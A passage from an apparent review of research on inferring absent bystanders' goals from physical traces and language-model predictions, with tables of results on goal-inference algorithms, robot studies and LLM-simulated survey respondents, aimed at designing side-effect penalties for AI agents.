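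Children also take into account how hard it would have been to leave no trace. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) asked them which of two bowls holding different materials somebody had handled. Lifting an upturned cup full of rice will probably scatter some grains, whereas someone can lift and replace a cup with a few large stones in it without leaving a trace. A clean table is therefore better evidence that nobody touched the rice than that nobody touched the stones. The same reasoning would help an agent in the room with the far-away vase, where the lack of traces only shows that Alice had no reason to go there.

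A trace is also less informative when something else explains it. People tend to take order as a sign that somebody was there, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that this tendency can disappear or reverse when gravity could have produced the order. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, seven- to nine-year-olds were less likely to conclude that one of two identical designs was a copy if the design was efficient, since two people could easily have come up with it independently. Similarly, we can infer little about who uses a workshop from a sensible arrangement of tools, but perhaps a great deal from an awkward one that somebody has carefully maintained.

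### Objects placed as messages

People leave some traces deliberately. For example, someone might put a chair in a cleared parking space to ask other drivers not to park there, although any of them could move the chair in seconds. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes experiments by Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger on how people interpret such objects.

Participants saw ordinary objects, such as a chair, a plant or a pile of books, either in a doorway or beside it. People don't normally use these objects as signs, and could still get past them. The researchers also tested familiar signs such as traffic cones, and ran a version of the study with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon.

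| Objects and participants | Would stay away: object in the doorway | Would stay away: object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects, 160 people in the US | 87.5% | 60% |
| Ordinary objects, 133 Tsimane' adults | 86% | 30% |
| Familiar signs, 60 people in the US | 100% | 93% |

The 60% is not reliably different from chance. People therefore read a message into a small obstacle even without an agreed meaning, while they took a traffic cone to mean "keep out" wherever it stood. But the questions encouraged these interpretations, because they offered only two answers, to enter or to stay away, and in the American studies they also presupposed that somebody was trying to communicate. When another 80 people had to pick which of two doors carried a message, 72.5% chose the one with the object in the way.

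Lopez-Brau's model gives a person who finds such an object this utility for an action a:

U(a) = own reward − own cost + φ · P(the other person wants a)

The parameter φ measures how cooperative the person is and works much like the caring coefficient α₂. The probability comes from asking why anyone would have bothered to place the object. With φ = 0, the chair is only a slight nuisance.

To test the model's numerical predictions, the researchers showed 80 people maps on which a farmer had placed one to three boulders to keep hikers away from pomegranates. The researchers told half the participants that hikers would mistake the boulders for part of the landscape, and this group took more boulders to mean that the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit more. They told the other half that hikers would know the boulders were deliberate, and this group took one boulder to mean that the farmer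 expected hikers to cooperate, and three to mean that the farmer did not. Across both groups, participants' judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.97. For a version of the model that ignored the extra effort the boulders caused hikers, the correlation was only 0.29.

These results complicate any method that infers how much people care from how much effort they made. The farmer with one boulder may want the pomegranates left alone just as much as the farmer with three, but trust passers-by more. Penalising irreversible changes, as relative reachability does, wouldn't solve the problem. Moving the chair is easy to undo, so it would hardly be penalised, but whoever reserved the space could lose it. An agent would need to recognise that some objects matter because of what people use them to communicate.

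### Inferring a goal from one snapshot

The crumb model is very slow because it simulates complete journeys and discards those that don't pass through the right square. Even in a room of fewer than 49 squares, it took more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) obtained comparable results with 10.

Their evidence is a snapshot x of an unfinished activity. To apply Bayes' rule, they need the likelihood P(x | g), the probability of that snapshot if the person has goal g. This is hard to compute because it requires summing over every place the person could have started and every path from there to the goal. As with the crumbs, each path through x is weighted in inverse proportion to its length, because the snapshot could have come from any moment along it.

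Chandra and colleagues borrowed their solution from computer graphics. A program that draws a lit room would waste most of its effort if it followed light rays out from the lamp, since few of them reach the camera. It starts at the camera and traces the rays backwards. For each possible goal, the new algorithm does much the same with people:

1. It starts at the observed state and simulates the person's future as far as the goal.
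2. It returns to the observed state and builds a past, one step at a time, going backwards. Every path now passes through the snapshot, so none is wasted.
3. It favours earlier states from which someone with that goal would probably have moved to the current one. This is importance sampling, and the algorithm has to correct for the favouritism. If the person would make a move with probability 0.2 but the algorithm selects it with probability 0.5, it multiplies the path's weight by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.
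4. Before each backward step, it stops with probability 1/d, a rule known as Russian roulette. With d = 10, one path in ten stops at each point, and the algorithm divides the weight of each survivor by 0.9. Long pasts then count for the right amount on average, although it follows few of them.
5. When a path stops, its score is P(start) · w · d / length, where P(start) is the prior probability of starting there and w is the accumulated weight. The factor d corrects for the chance of stopping at that point.

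The average score estimates P(x | g), which the algorithm combines with the prior for g. If there are few possible starting points, such as red houses in a city, the algorithm can also simulate some journeys forwards from them and join these to the backward paths where they meet.

Chandra and colleagues tried this on the original room, on a larger grid with locked doors and keys, and on a task with lettered blocks. In the block task, somebody was spelling a word when a fire alarm made them leave, and the observer had to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched. This task is the closest to a bystander's abandoned workshop because the person has gone, whereas the snapshots in the other two show where the person is.

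The researchers measured error by the share of probability that a method put on the wrong answers, from 0 to 1. For the correct probabilities, they used their own algorithm with 1,000 samples:

| Task | Earlier method, 10 samples | New method, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Room with two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Room, person could start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, person holding none | 0.409 | 0.108 |
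| Lettered blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The new method is clearly better, but this choice of reference exaggerates its advantage. With 10,000 samples from the earlier method as the reference, the errors in the third row were 0.672 and 0.410. An error of 0.358 on the blocks is also large for an agent that has to decide what to leave alone, although the agent could take more samples. Chandra and colleagues also collected judgements from 200 people, which correlated strongly with the algorithm's answers in all three settings.

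The method removes two of RLSP's assumptions. Random stopping lets it consider pasts of every length, so it does not need RLSP's fixed number of past steps, T. The snapshot can also come from any point in the person's plan, not only the end. The half-finished drawer in the workshop is therefore evidence that the person wanted a finished one.

But the method would be less useful for the vase, because it treats each goal as a single state that the person is trying to reach, and everything else matters only through the effort of getting there. This suits "build a cabinet" better than "don't break anything on the way". For goals of the first kind, the method fits a side-effect penalty rather well. It returns a probability for each goal, and its planner already calculates how much effort it takes to reach the goal from a given state. A penalty could multiply that probability by the extra effort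 the agent's actions would cause.

### Agreement and accuracy

These correlations don't measure how often people or the models are right about an absent person. Nobody walked through the room, and the experimenters placed the crumbs to produce some easy cases and some ambiguous ones. They told participants that the person was equally likely to use any door and would go straight to one of the corners. If every corner is also equally likely to be the goal, the model's answer is correct by definition under these rules. The experiment therefore shows that people reason well when the rules are simple and known. In a real workshop the assumptions may be false, and a model that makes the same assumptions as people will also make their mistakes.

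Social psychologists use "cue utilisation" for how people turn physical cues into judgements, and "cue validity" for whether those judgements are accurate. The experiments above are about cue utilisation.

Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, asked 100 people to draw routes to a fridge and back through simulated apartments. Half were fetching a snack. The other half were stealing a flatmate's, and knew they would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back. The thieves' return routes were about two squares longer because they took detours to avoid incriminating themselves. Another 100 people then judged from crumbs who had taken the snack, and were less certain when they knew the culprit might be hiding it. Teo and colleagues conclude that people plan such deception better than they see through it. Bystanders may have innocent reasons to hide their traces, such as privacy, and an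 agent that assumes they take the shortest route will misread them.

Yang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied both sides of the problem in simulated kitchens in *From chopped to cooked*. In the first study, participants judged whether a kitchen's designer had meant it for tomato salad or onion salad. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with other people's estimates of how much quicker one salad would be to make than the other. But the researchers had laid out these kitchens by hand to cover a range of cases, so the correlation again shows only that the two sets of judgments agree.

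In the second study, 200 people placed a block of furniture to help a cook make one of the two salads. These designers had real goals, so the results allow a rough estimate of how well an observer could infer them. The placements for the two salads differed by 0.373 on the same 0-to-1 scale as the errors above. Someone who knew exactly how often designers chose each position for each salad could therefore name the right salad about 69% of the time (0.5 + 0.373/2), compared with 50% by guessing. When the cook didn't know which salad to make, which gave designers a reason to signal it, the figure rises only to 72%. Both figures are probably too high, because chance differences between samples inflate them. Asking new participants to guess which salad each kitchen was arranged for would test accuracy directly.

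Even the 69% figure depends on having only two possible answers. The crumb study offered three corners and the snapshot study three gems, and in every case the experimenters supplied the options. Suppose the workshop visitor who dropped the crumbs was going to open a window. A model whose only candidate goals are the hook and the scrap heap will still give the hook a probability of 0.8. Chandra and colleagues' algorithm also works through the goals one by one, so doubling the number of goals doubles the running time. They suggest sampling goals as well as paths, which would make a long list manageable, but somebody would still have to define the set of goals to sample from.

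## Language models as a source of plausible goals

A large language model can propose goals that nobody has listed in advance, because its training text includes many people explaining what they want and why they did something. From a description of the workshop, it can suggest that the next visitor may want to build a cabinet, return a borrowed drill or get out of the rain. A side-effect penalty also needs a probability for each goal and an estimate of what the person would lose.

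### What the model can supply

Researchers have given language models several different jobs in goal inference:

| Job for the language model | What comes back | What a penalty still needs |
|---|---|---|
| List what people here might want | A set of goals | Probabilities and losses |
| Score each goal against the evidence | A ranking | Scores that can serve as probabilities, and losses |
| Estimate how likely each action is under each goal | Likelihoods for Bayes' rule | A prior, and losses |
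| Write a model of the environment and the person | A program from which a planner can calculate likelihoods and values | A prior |

A list of goals determines only which goals have nonzero probability. Giving them all the same probability would make the prior uniform again, so it would depend on how the list is drawn up.

A ranking isn't enough either, because the penalty multiplies each loss by a probability. The cabinet goal might come first among 100 goals with a probability of 0.6 or of 0.05. Taking the key has an expected loss of 6 units in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Leaving it loses the agent 1 unit, so the agent would leave the key in the first case and take it in the second. Ideally the probabilities would be calibrated, so that goals given a probability of 0.2 are right about one time in five. Most studies instead measure how often the top guess is right, or how closely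 the answers match people's judgements.

### The Lego car

Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, imagine a robot that has to tidy a desk on which someone has built an elaborate Lego sports car. Tidying could mean taking the car apart and putting it away, but most people would leave it alone. The robot has no instructions about the car and does not ask the owner, so it relies on GPT-4's expectations about what is appropriate:

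1. The robot starts with a list of the objects on the desk.
2. GPT-4 considers how to tidy each object properly and asks what it needs to know, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
3. GPT-4 picks an angle, and the robot takes a close-up photograph from there.
4. A vision-language model answers the question from the close-up.
5. After one or more rounds of this, GPT-4 chooses among five ways of dealing with the object.

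Moving the camera to get missing information is called active perception. Kwon and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, mostly office desks. For each object, five crowdworkers chose the most appropriate option, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

Their main result is an average improvement of 12.9% across three comparisons. The method beat a version that asked no questions by 27.7%. It beat one that asked purely factual questions, such as what colour a cup was, by 5%, and one that had to answer its questions from the overview photograph by 6%. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions at all, and the close-ups added little. On a real robot arm, the average improvement was 15%, but that test had only 11 objects, which the researchers had chosen to have unambiguous answers.

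The crowdworkers agreed with each other only 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about taste, such as how dirty a thing has to be before it needs cleaning. Kwon and colleagues added information about personal preferences to eight questions that their system and a human judge had both got wrong in the same way, and accuracy on these questions improved by 86% on average.

GPT-4 chooses this robot's action, and the robot never forms a probability distribution over people's goals. The choice combines how likely someone is to want the car with how much they would mind losing it. An agent needs both to decide, but a designer can't check either one separately or update the probability when new evidence arrives.

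### What newer models change

Vision was a weak point in 2023. Even with close-ups that GPT-4 chose, the better of two vision-language models answered only 56% of the follow-up questions correctly. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has since tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in simulated homes, offices and shops.

Each simulated user has preferences from a collection of 290, such as keeping perishables in the fridge or cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. The model receives three episodes of the user's earlier behaviour, followed by a vague instruction in a new room. It has to name the preference that applies. In a second condition, it receives only the instruction and the room.

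| Model and input | Handling and placement, with earlier behaviour | Handling and placement, without | Order of tasks, with earlier behaviour | Order of tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written logs | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, written logs | 90% | 82% | 77% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |

The results without earlier behaviour matter most for bystanders, because they show how well a model can infer preferences from general expectations alone. Two of the models named 82% of the handling and placement preferences this way. But a score that high is only possible if most of the simulated users want the usual thing. If half of them kept eggs in the fridge and half in the pantry, no general expectation could be right about more than half. The designers chose the preferences, so the 82% does not measure how often a real person shares the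 model's default. General expectations were nearly useless for predicting the order in which people do things.

Vision also remains a problem. The written logs describe the scene perfectly, which no robot's camera would, and Gemini did much worse from video. Concealed intentions may be even harder to infer. In *How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025), GPT-4 was the best of four models at interpreting pictures of people, but none recognised that someone intended to cheat in an exam.

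### Proposing goals and filtering them

The first goal that comes to mind may not fit what the person has done, so *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast source of guesses with a slower check. It uses a lettered-block task like the one in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, but the observer watches the person stack the blocks and has no short list of words to choose from. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities per round.

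Suppose the tower reads "ink" and there is a P on the table. "Pink" is an obvious guess. Then the person puts a T on top of the P. They would have to take the T off again to spell "pink", so that guess now looks poor.

After every action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes N new goals by completing the partial words on the table, using a simple statistical model of letter sequences.
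2. For each new goal, a planner works out how someone with that goal would probably have acted from the beginning, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice.
3. It gives each new goal the weight P(goal) · P(actions | goal) / Q(goal), where Q(goal) is the probability of proposing that goal.
4. It multiplies the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
5. It draws N goals at random from the whole collection, in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

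Dividing by Q keeps a goal from becoming more probable merely because the algorithm proposes it often. Suppose the cabinet and the sculpture have equal priors and fit the visitor's actions equally well, but the algorithm proposes the cabinet ten times as often. Each cabinet proposal then counts for a tenth as much, and the two goals end up equally probable on average. A designer who used a large language model to propose goals would want the same correction, but Q would be harder to calculate because the model can word one goal in many ways.

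Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared each method's guesses with those of 100 participants over 16 rounds, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The full algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without the check scored 0.30 to 0.32. Guesses from two halves of the human sample overlapped by 0.44. The algorithm gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 with two goals in its collection and 0.18 with ten. Using fifty goals did not raise it further.

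A small collection is thus enough for guessing a word, but a penalty also has to cover improbable goals with large losses. If the sculptor's goal has a posterior probability of 0.001, the random draw in step 5 would keep it only about 5% of the time, even with 50 places, yet the sculptor would lose 200 units if the agent threw out the wood.

Word frequencies from ordinary text, used as a prior, matched people's guesses poorly, and a much flatter distribution matched them best. If tempering takes its usual form, which raises each frequency to the power of 1/4, a word that is 10,000 times as common gets only 10 times the prior probability. How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often they try to do it, so the probabilities a language model assigns to goals may need similar flattening.

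### Language models inside Bayes' rule

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left the use of large language models to future work. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in food and estimate, at each step, how likely each possible action was under each hypothesis. A separate calculation applied Bayes' rule.

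In their first test, a person walks towards a Japanese restaurant without knowing whether it is open, finds it closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Starting from a uniform prior, the researchers compared their method with other ways of prompting:

| Procedure | Probability of the natural conclusion |
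|---|---|
| Separate likelihoods, then Bayes' rule | 48.4% |
| Ask GPT-4o to reason step by step | 11.9% |
| ReAct, which prompts for repeated reasoning | 3.7% |
| Ask GPT-4o directly | 1.2% |
| Reflexion, which prompts for reflection on earlier answers | 0.3% |

The answers ranged from 0.3% to 48.4% on the same evidence, so a designer who simply asks a language model for probabilities should not put much trust in them. The Bayesian version correctly lowered its figure to 0.3% when the person walked away from the Japanese restaurant even though it was open.

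A second test compared seven language models' answers about ten different walks with those of an exact Bayesian observer. This is the closest any of these studies comes to checking the probabilities themselves. With the full method, all seven models' answers correlated significantly with the observer's, and GPT-4o's correlation was 0.94. No model's answers correlated significantly when the researchers asked it directly or told it to think step by step.

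The method was less reliable in a benchmark where someone searches an apartment for an object. It identified the goal in 67.5% of cases, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person searching was wrong about where things were, the method's accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for people.

Another of their examples resembles the vase that nobody walked past. A simulated office worker called Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but on three of four occasions illness or a lack of options leads her to eat something else. Direct prompting put 62% of the probability on a taste for plain or comfort food and only 5% on Alice's two real preferences. The Bayesian version put 37% on those two preferences because it accounted for how little choice she had had.

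Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which could then become entrenched. This is a particular concern with bystanders, because an agent that has only glimpsed someone has little evidence to correct the stereotype.

### Writing a model of the person

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong et al., 2025) has the language model write a program instead of estimating each likelihood. Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the instructions and pictures of a grid to write down the rules of the environment, the person's possible goals, and what the person can see. A planner uses this program to calculate how someone with each goal would act. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, starting from a uniform prior.

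The researchers compared the results with people's judgements in several tasks. For the models they prompted directly, they averaged three answers because single answers varied more and matched people's judgements less well.

| What the observer infers | Written model and planner | OpenAI o3, prompted directly | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
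| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| How tiring the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Which gem a player wants, ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Which gem a player wants, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

These figures are correlations, so they measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The method needed the planner. When Gemini wrote the program but had to draw the conclusions itself, its correlation for the food trucks was only 0.19. But o3 did about as well as the full method on several tasks, so the method's advantage may shrink as models improve.

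The restaurant test showed that a prompt can change the answer when it shouldn't. The last row shows that a prompt can also fail to change the answer when it should. The pictures were the same as in the game with ordinary keys, but the instructions said that a key could open every door of its colour. In one case, this rule made a second gem as likely a target as the first. People and the planner adjusted their answers, while the directly prompted models still favoured the first gem.

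A written model of this kind would suit a side-effect penalty better than a list of scored goals, because the planner can calculate how well the person could do from any state, including those the acting agent might leave behind. The astronaut task also covers how much someone values something, which the household systems didn't learn. But the program reads its grids one square at a time and needs an explicit list of possible actions, so it isn't ready for a real workshop.

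*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents people's behaviour with programs instead of goals. It uses a language model to write short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the grid clockwise", and weights them using Bayes' rule. The weighted programs predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. But these programs predict what someone will do without showing what they would lose if they couldn't do it. An agent could perhaps run the program in a workshop without a key and see whether the routine fails.

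The best prompt also depended on whom the programs had to describe. For scripted characters, strict instructions about a program's structure worked as well as looser ones. For real people, somewhat looser instructions were better, and in a household simulator the strict ones did significantly worse.

### Working alongside the person

Other recent studies test robots that work with the person whose goal they are inferring. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a robot helps someone cook. The person states a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts collecting ingredients. A language model lists the dishes that fit, scores each one, and revises the list after every action.

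The robot can also ask questions, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asks when its uncertainty about the goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then gradually falls. The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the possible answers would reduce its uncertainty.

The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions with their method, BALI, using 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. GOOD, an earlier method, infers goals from dialogue alone.

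| Method | Top guess correct | Correct dish among top three | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions alone | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

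Combining speech and actions nearly always put the right dish among the top three guesses, but it hardly improved the top guess. Improving the top guess required asking the person about two questions per session. The language model was thus good at producing a short list but much less good at ordering it. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and only three people tried the method with a real robot.

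In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure out of coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side. For each of four candidate pictures, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what they had done. The robot started with a probability of 0.25 for each picture and updated these probabilities twice per game.

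| Robot's method | Average steps | Average trust score (68.6 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The average probability of the correct picture rose after each update. But with only five participants, the difference between 5.2 and 6.4 steps is weak evidence that inferring the goal helped. Four of the five people gave up in frustration on the robot with the 10.2 figure, so that number isn't a completion time. In simulation, that robot's policy had finished every game, in an average of five steps, when its partner was a policy of the same kind. A robot that has only worked with partners like itself may do badly with anyone who behaves differently.

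### People who are not there

In nearly all of these tests, the observer can watch the person whose goals it is inferring, and often it is helping them. That person can give instructions that narrow down the possible goals, answer questions, and object when the robot gets it wrong. An absent bystander does none of this. In the cooking study, the method that used only the person's actions, without their stated preferences or answers, had a top guess that was right half the time. Even that method had to see the actions, which isn't possible when the bystander is absent.

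Inferring the user's goal more accurately doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. A robot that knows exactly which dish its user wants may still take the last onion from another cook. When Yang and colleagues measured harm to bystanders in grid-shaped rooms, it depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability, as well as on the room.

No published study appears to have tested a language model's guesses about an absent bystander's goals against that bystander's own account. The Lego car study comes closest, because the robot sees only what somebody left on a desk. But its correct answers came from crowdworkers who did not know the desk's owner, and they chose how to tidy an object without saying what anybody wanted it for. One condition in Xu and colleagues' benchmark leaves out the person's earlier behaviour but still includes an instruction from them.

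In a fairly simple direct test, the people who photograph their desks would also say what each object is for and how much they would mind losing it. A language model would receive only the photographs and assign probabilities to possible goals. The researchers could then check its list of goals and its calibration, and test whether a Bayesian filter improves the probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm already proposes goals based on half-finished words on the table, much as a half-finished drawer suggests that someone is building a chest of drawers. The algorithm checks these proposals against a record of actions, but Chandra and colleagues' snapshot method could replace that record with simulated pasts.

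For bystanders who have never been in the room, the agent would still have only the language model's general predictions.

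## Survey comparisons: whose goals language models predict

A language model's general predictions can protect an unknown bystander only if they reflect how many people want each thing. Surveys offer a way to check this because they record how many people gave each answer. Researchers ask a model to answer survey questions as a particular kind of person would, or to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer, and compare the results with people's actual answers.

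Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built an early test from 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. One OpenAI model tuned with human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, such as more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a real American survey, but its individual ratings varied less.

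### Comparison with a uniform distribution

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score measures how much a model improves on a uniform distribution, which is also the obvious alternative for a side-effect penalty. In simplified form:

score = 100 · (1 − distance from model to people / distance from uniform to people)

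The distance is again the share of misplaced probability. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than a uniform guess. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Larger models generally did better.

A good score does not guarantee good protection, as an invented example shows. Suppose visitors to the workshop have three possible goals:

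| Goal | True share | Model's estimate | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cabinet | 70% | 90% | 33% |
| Make a picture frame | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| Repair a violin | 10% | 2% | 33% |

This model would score 45, higher than any model in SimBench. Suppose the agent is about to throw out a jar of special glue. A violin repairer would lose 20 units if the agent threw it out, and the agent would lose 1 unit by keeping it. The true expected loss from throwing it out is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so the agent should keep it. The model's estimate gives an expected loss of 0.4, so the agent throws it out. The uniform distribution is further from the truth overall, but it gives an expected loss of 6.7, so an agent using it would keep the glue.

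The agent's decision changes when the estimated share falls below 5%. An estimate of half the true figure would therefore leave the decision unchanged, but an estimate of a fifth of it would not.

### Errors in the average

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one person, using detailed information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

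The twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Such an estimate is a poor substitute for a survey, but it may be more than an agent would otherwise know about the users of an unfamiliar building.

Some of the errors were consistently in one direction. In their answers, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. An agent that relied on them might underestimate how much bystanders mind being monitored or sorted by software, and AI systems could easily do both as a side effect.

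Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled out memorisation by registering GPT-4.1's predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area from real people's answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 then predicted the answers to 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey.

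The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Half of its averages were within about 0.06 of the real ones on a 0-to-1 scale. This is encouraging for an agent that needs to know what most people do.

### Answers that vary too little

The same simulation was much worse at predicting how far people differ. The average variance of its answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real residents. In the simulation, 85% of people walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with only 16% of real residents. Every simulated resident reported never cycling, but some real residents did cycle. In a goal distribution, this error would give cycling zero probability, and an agent could block the bicycle rack without penalty.

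The Baltimore variances can be roughly applied to the glue example. If a share p of people have a goal, the variance of the yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 10%. Shrinking this in the same proportion as in Baltimore, from 0.10 to 0.06, gives 0.054 and an estimated share of about 5.7%. The expected loss is then 1.15, so the agent still keeps the glue, but only narrowly. The example's fall from 10% to 2% is worse than the average error in Baltimore, but the errors on some individual questions were at least that large. For example, on a 0-to-1 scale, fear of deportation averaged 0.16 among real residents and 0.02 in the simulation.

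Peng and colleagues found the same problem across a wider range of subjects. Their twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in a Pew Research Center test also made some answers look nearly universal.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, attribute it to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Hu and colleagues argue that this first stage of training preserves a wide range of views, and that later training to follow instructions narrows the range.

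Hu and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the originals. A designer would normally choose a tuned model because it can follow the request to list people's goals, but it may predict those goals less accurately than the original model when a room's users want very different things.

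Making a model's wording more random does not restore the missing views. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, until its answers became incoherent. Even then, the answers were less diverse than people's on three of four measures.

### Errors about particular groups

Simulated answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups, because the model makes the members of each group too similar. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measured this in models given a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one. Answers on one topic also predicted answers on others too well, as though everyone followed an ideology on every topic.

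The Baltimore results were more mixed. The simulation usually predicted correctly whether Black or White residents would give the higher answer, and it was right about as often when comparing city and county residents. But it predicted the size of differences poorly. It predicted that full-time workers would be 0.95 standard deviations more satisfied with local businesses than unemployed people, and the real difference was 0.06. It had almost no success in ranking questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals, though in Baltimore the two groups answered most of these questions similarly.

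Group information can make predictions worse. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for others. On some questions, the models' answers did not reflect real differences in people's access to services.

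Other studies also find uneven errors, though not always for the same groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated people, and for those with strong political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In SimBench, asking the five best models to represent a group defined by religious practice lowered their scores by 9.9 points, compared with 1.2 for gender. For this test, Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

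Wang and colleagues studied a subtler error, in which a model portrays a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members describe themselves. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 identities. Some people wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. On questions about what life is like for someone with a given identity, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border.

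Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the text that mentions an identity comes from people who don't share it. Giving the model a name typical of a group, instead of the group's label, often made its answers for Black men and women closer to the answers that Black men and women gave. This would not help with traits that names don't reveal, such as impaired vision.

Such an error could affect both the goals a side-effect penalty includes and their probabilities. An agent might expect a blind visitor to want help crossing the workshop, when the visitor mainly wants every tool to stay where it was. Ratto's result suggests that an agent with a reliable survey average should not adjust it using a language model's predictions about the visitor's demographic group.

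### Newer models, fuller profiles and fine-tuning

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider these problems tractable, and recommend prompts with more context and fine-tuning, which means further training, on social science data. Peng and colleagues' study is a demanding test of the first idea, because it compared the same model with different amounts of information about each person:

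| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
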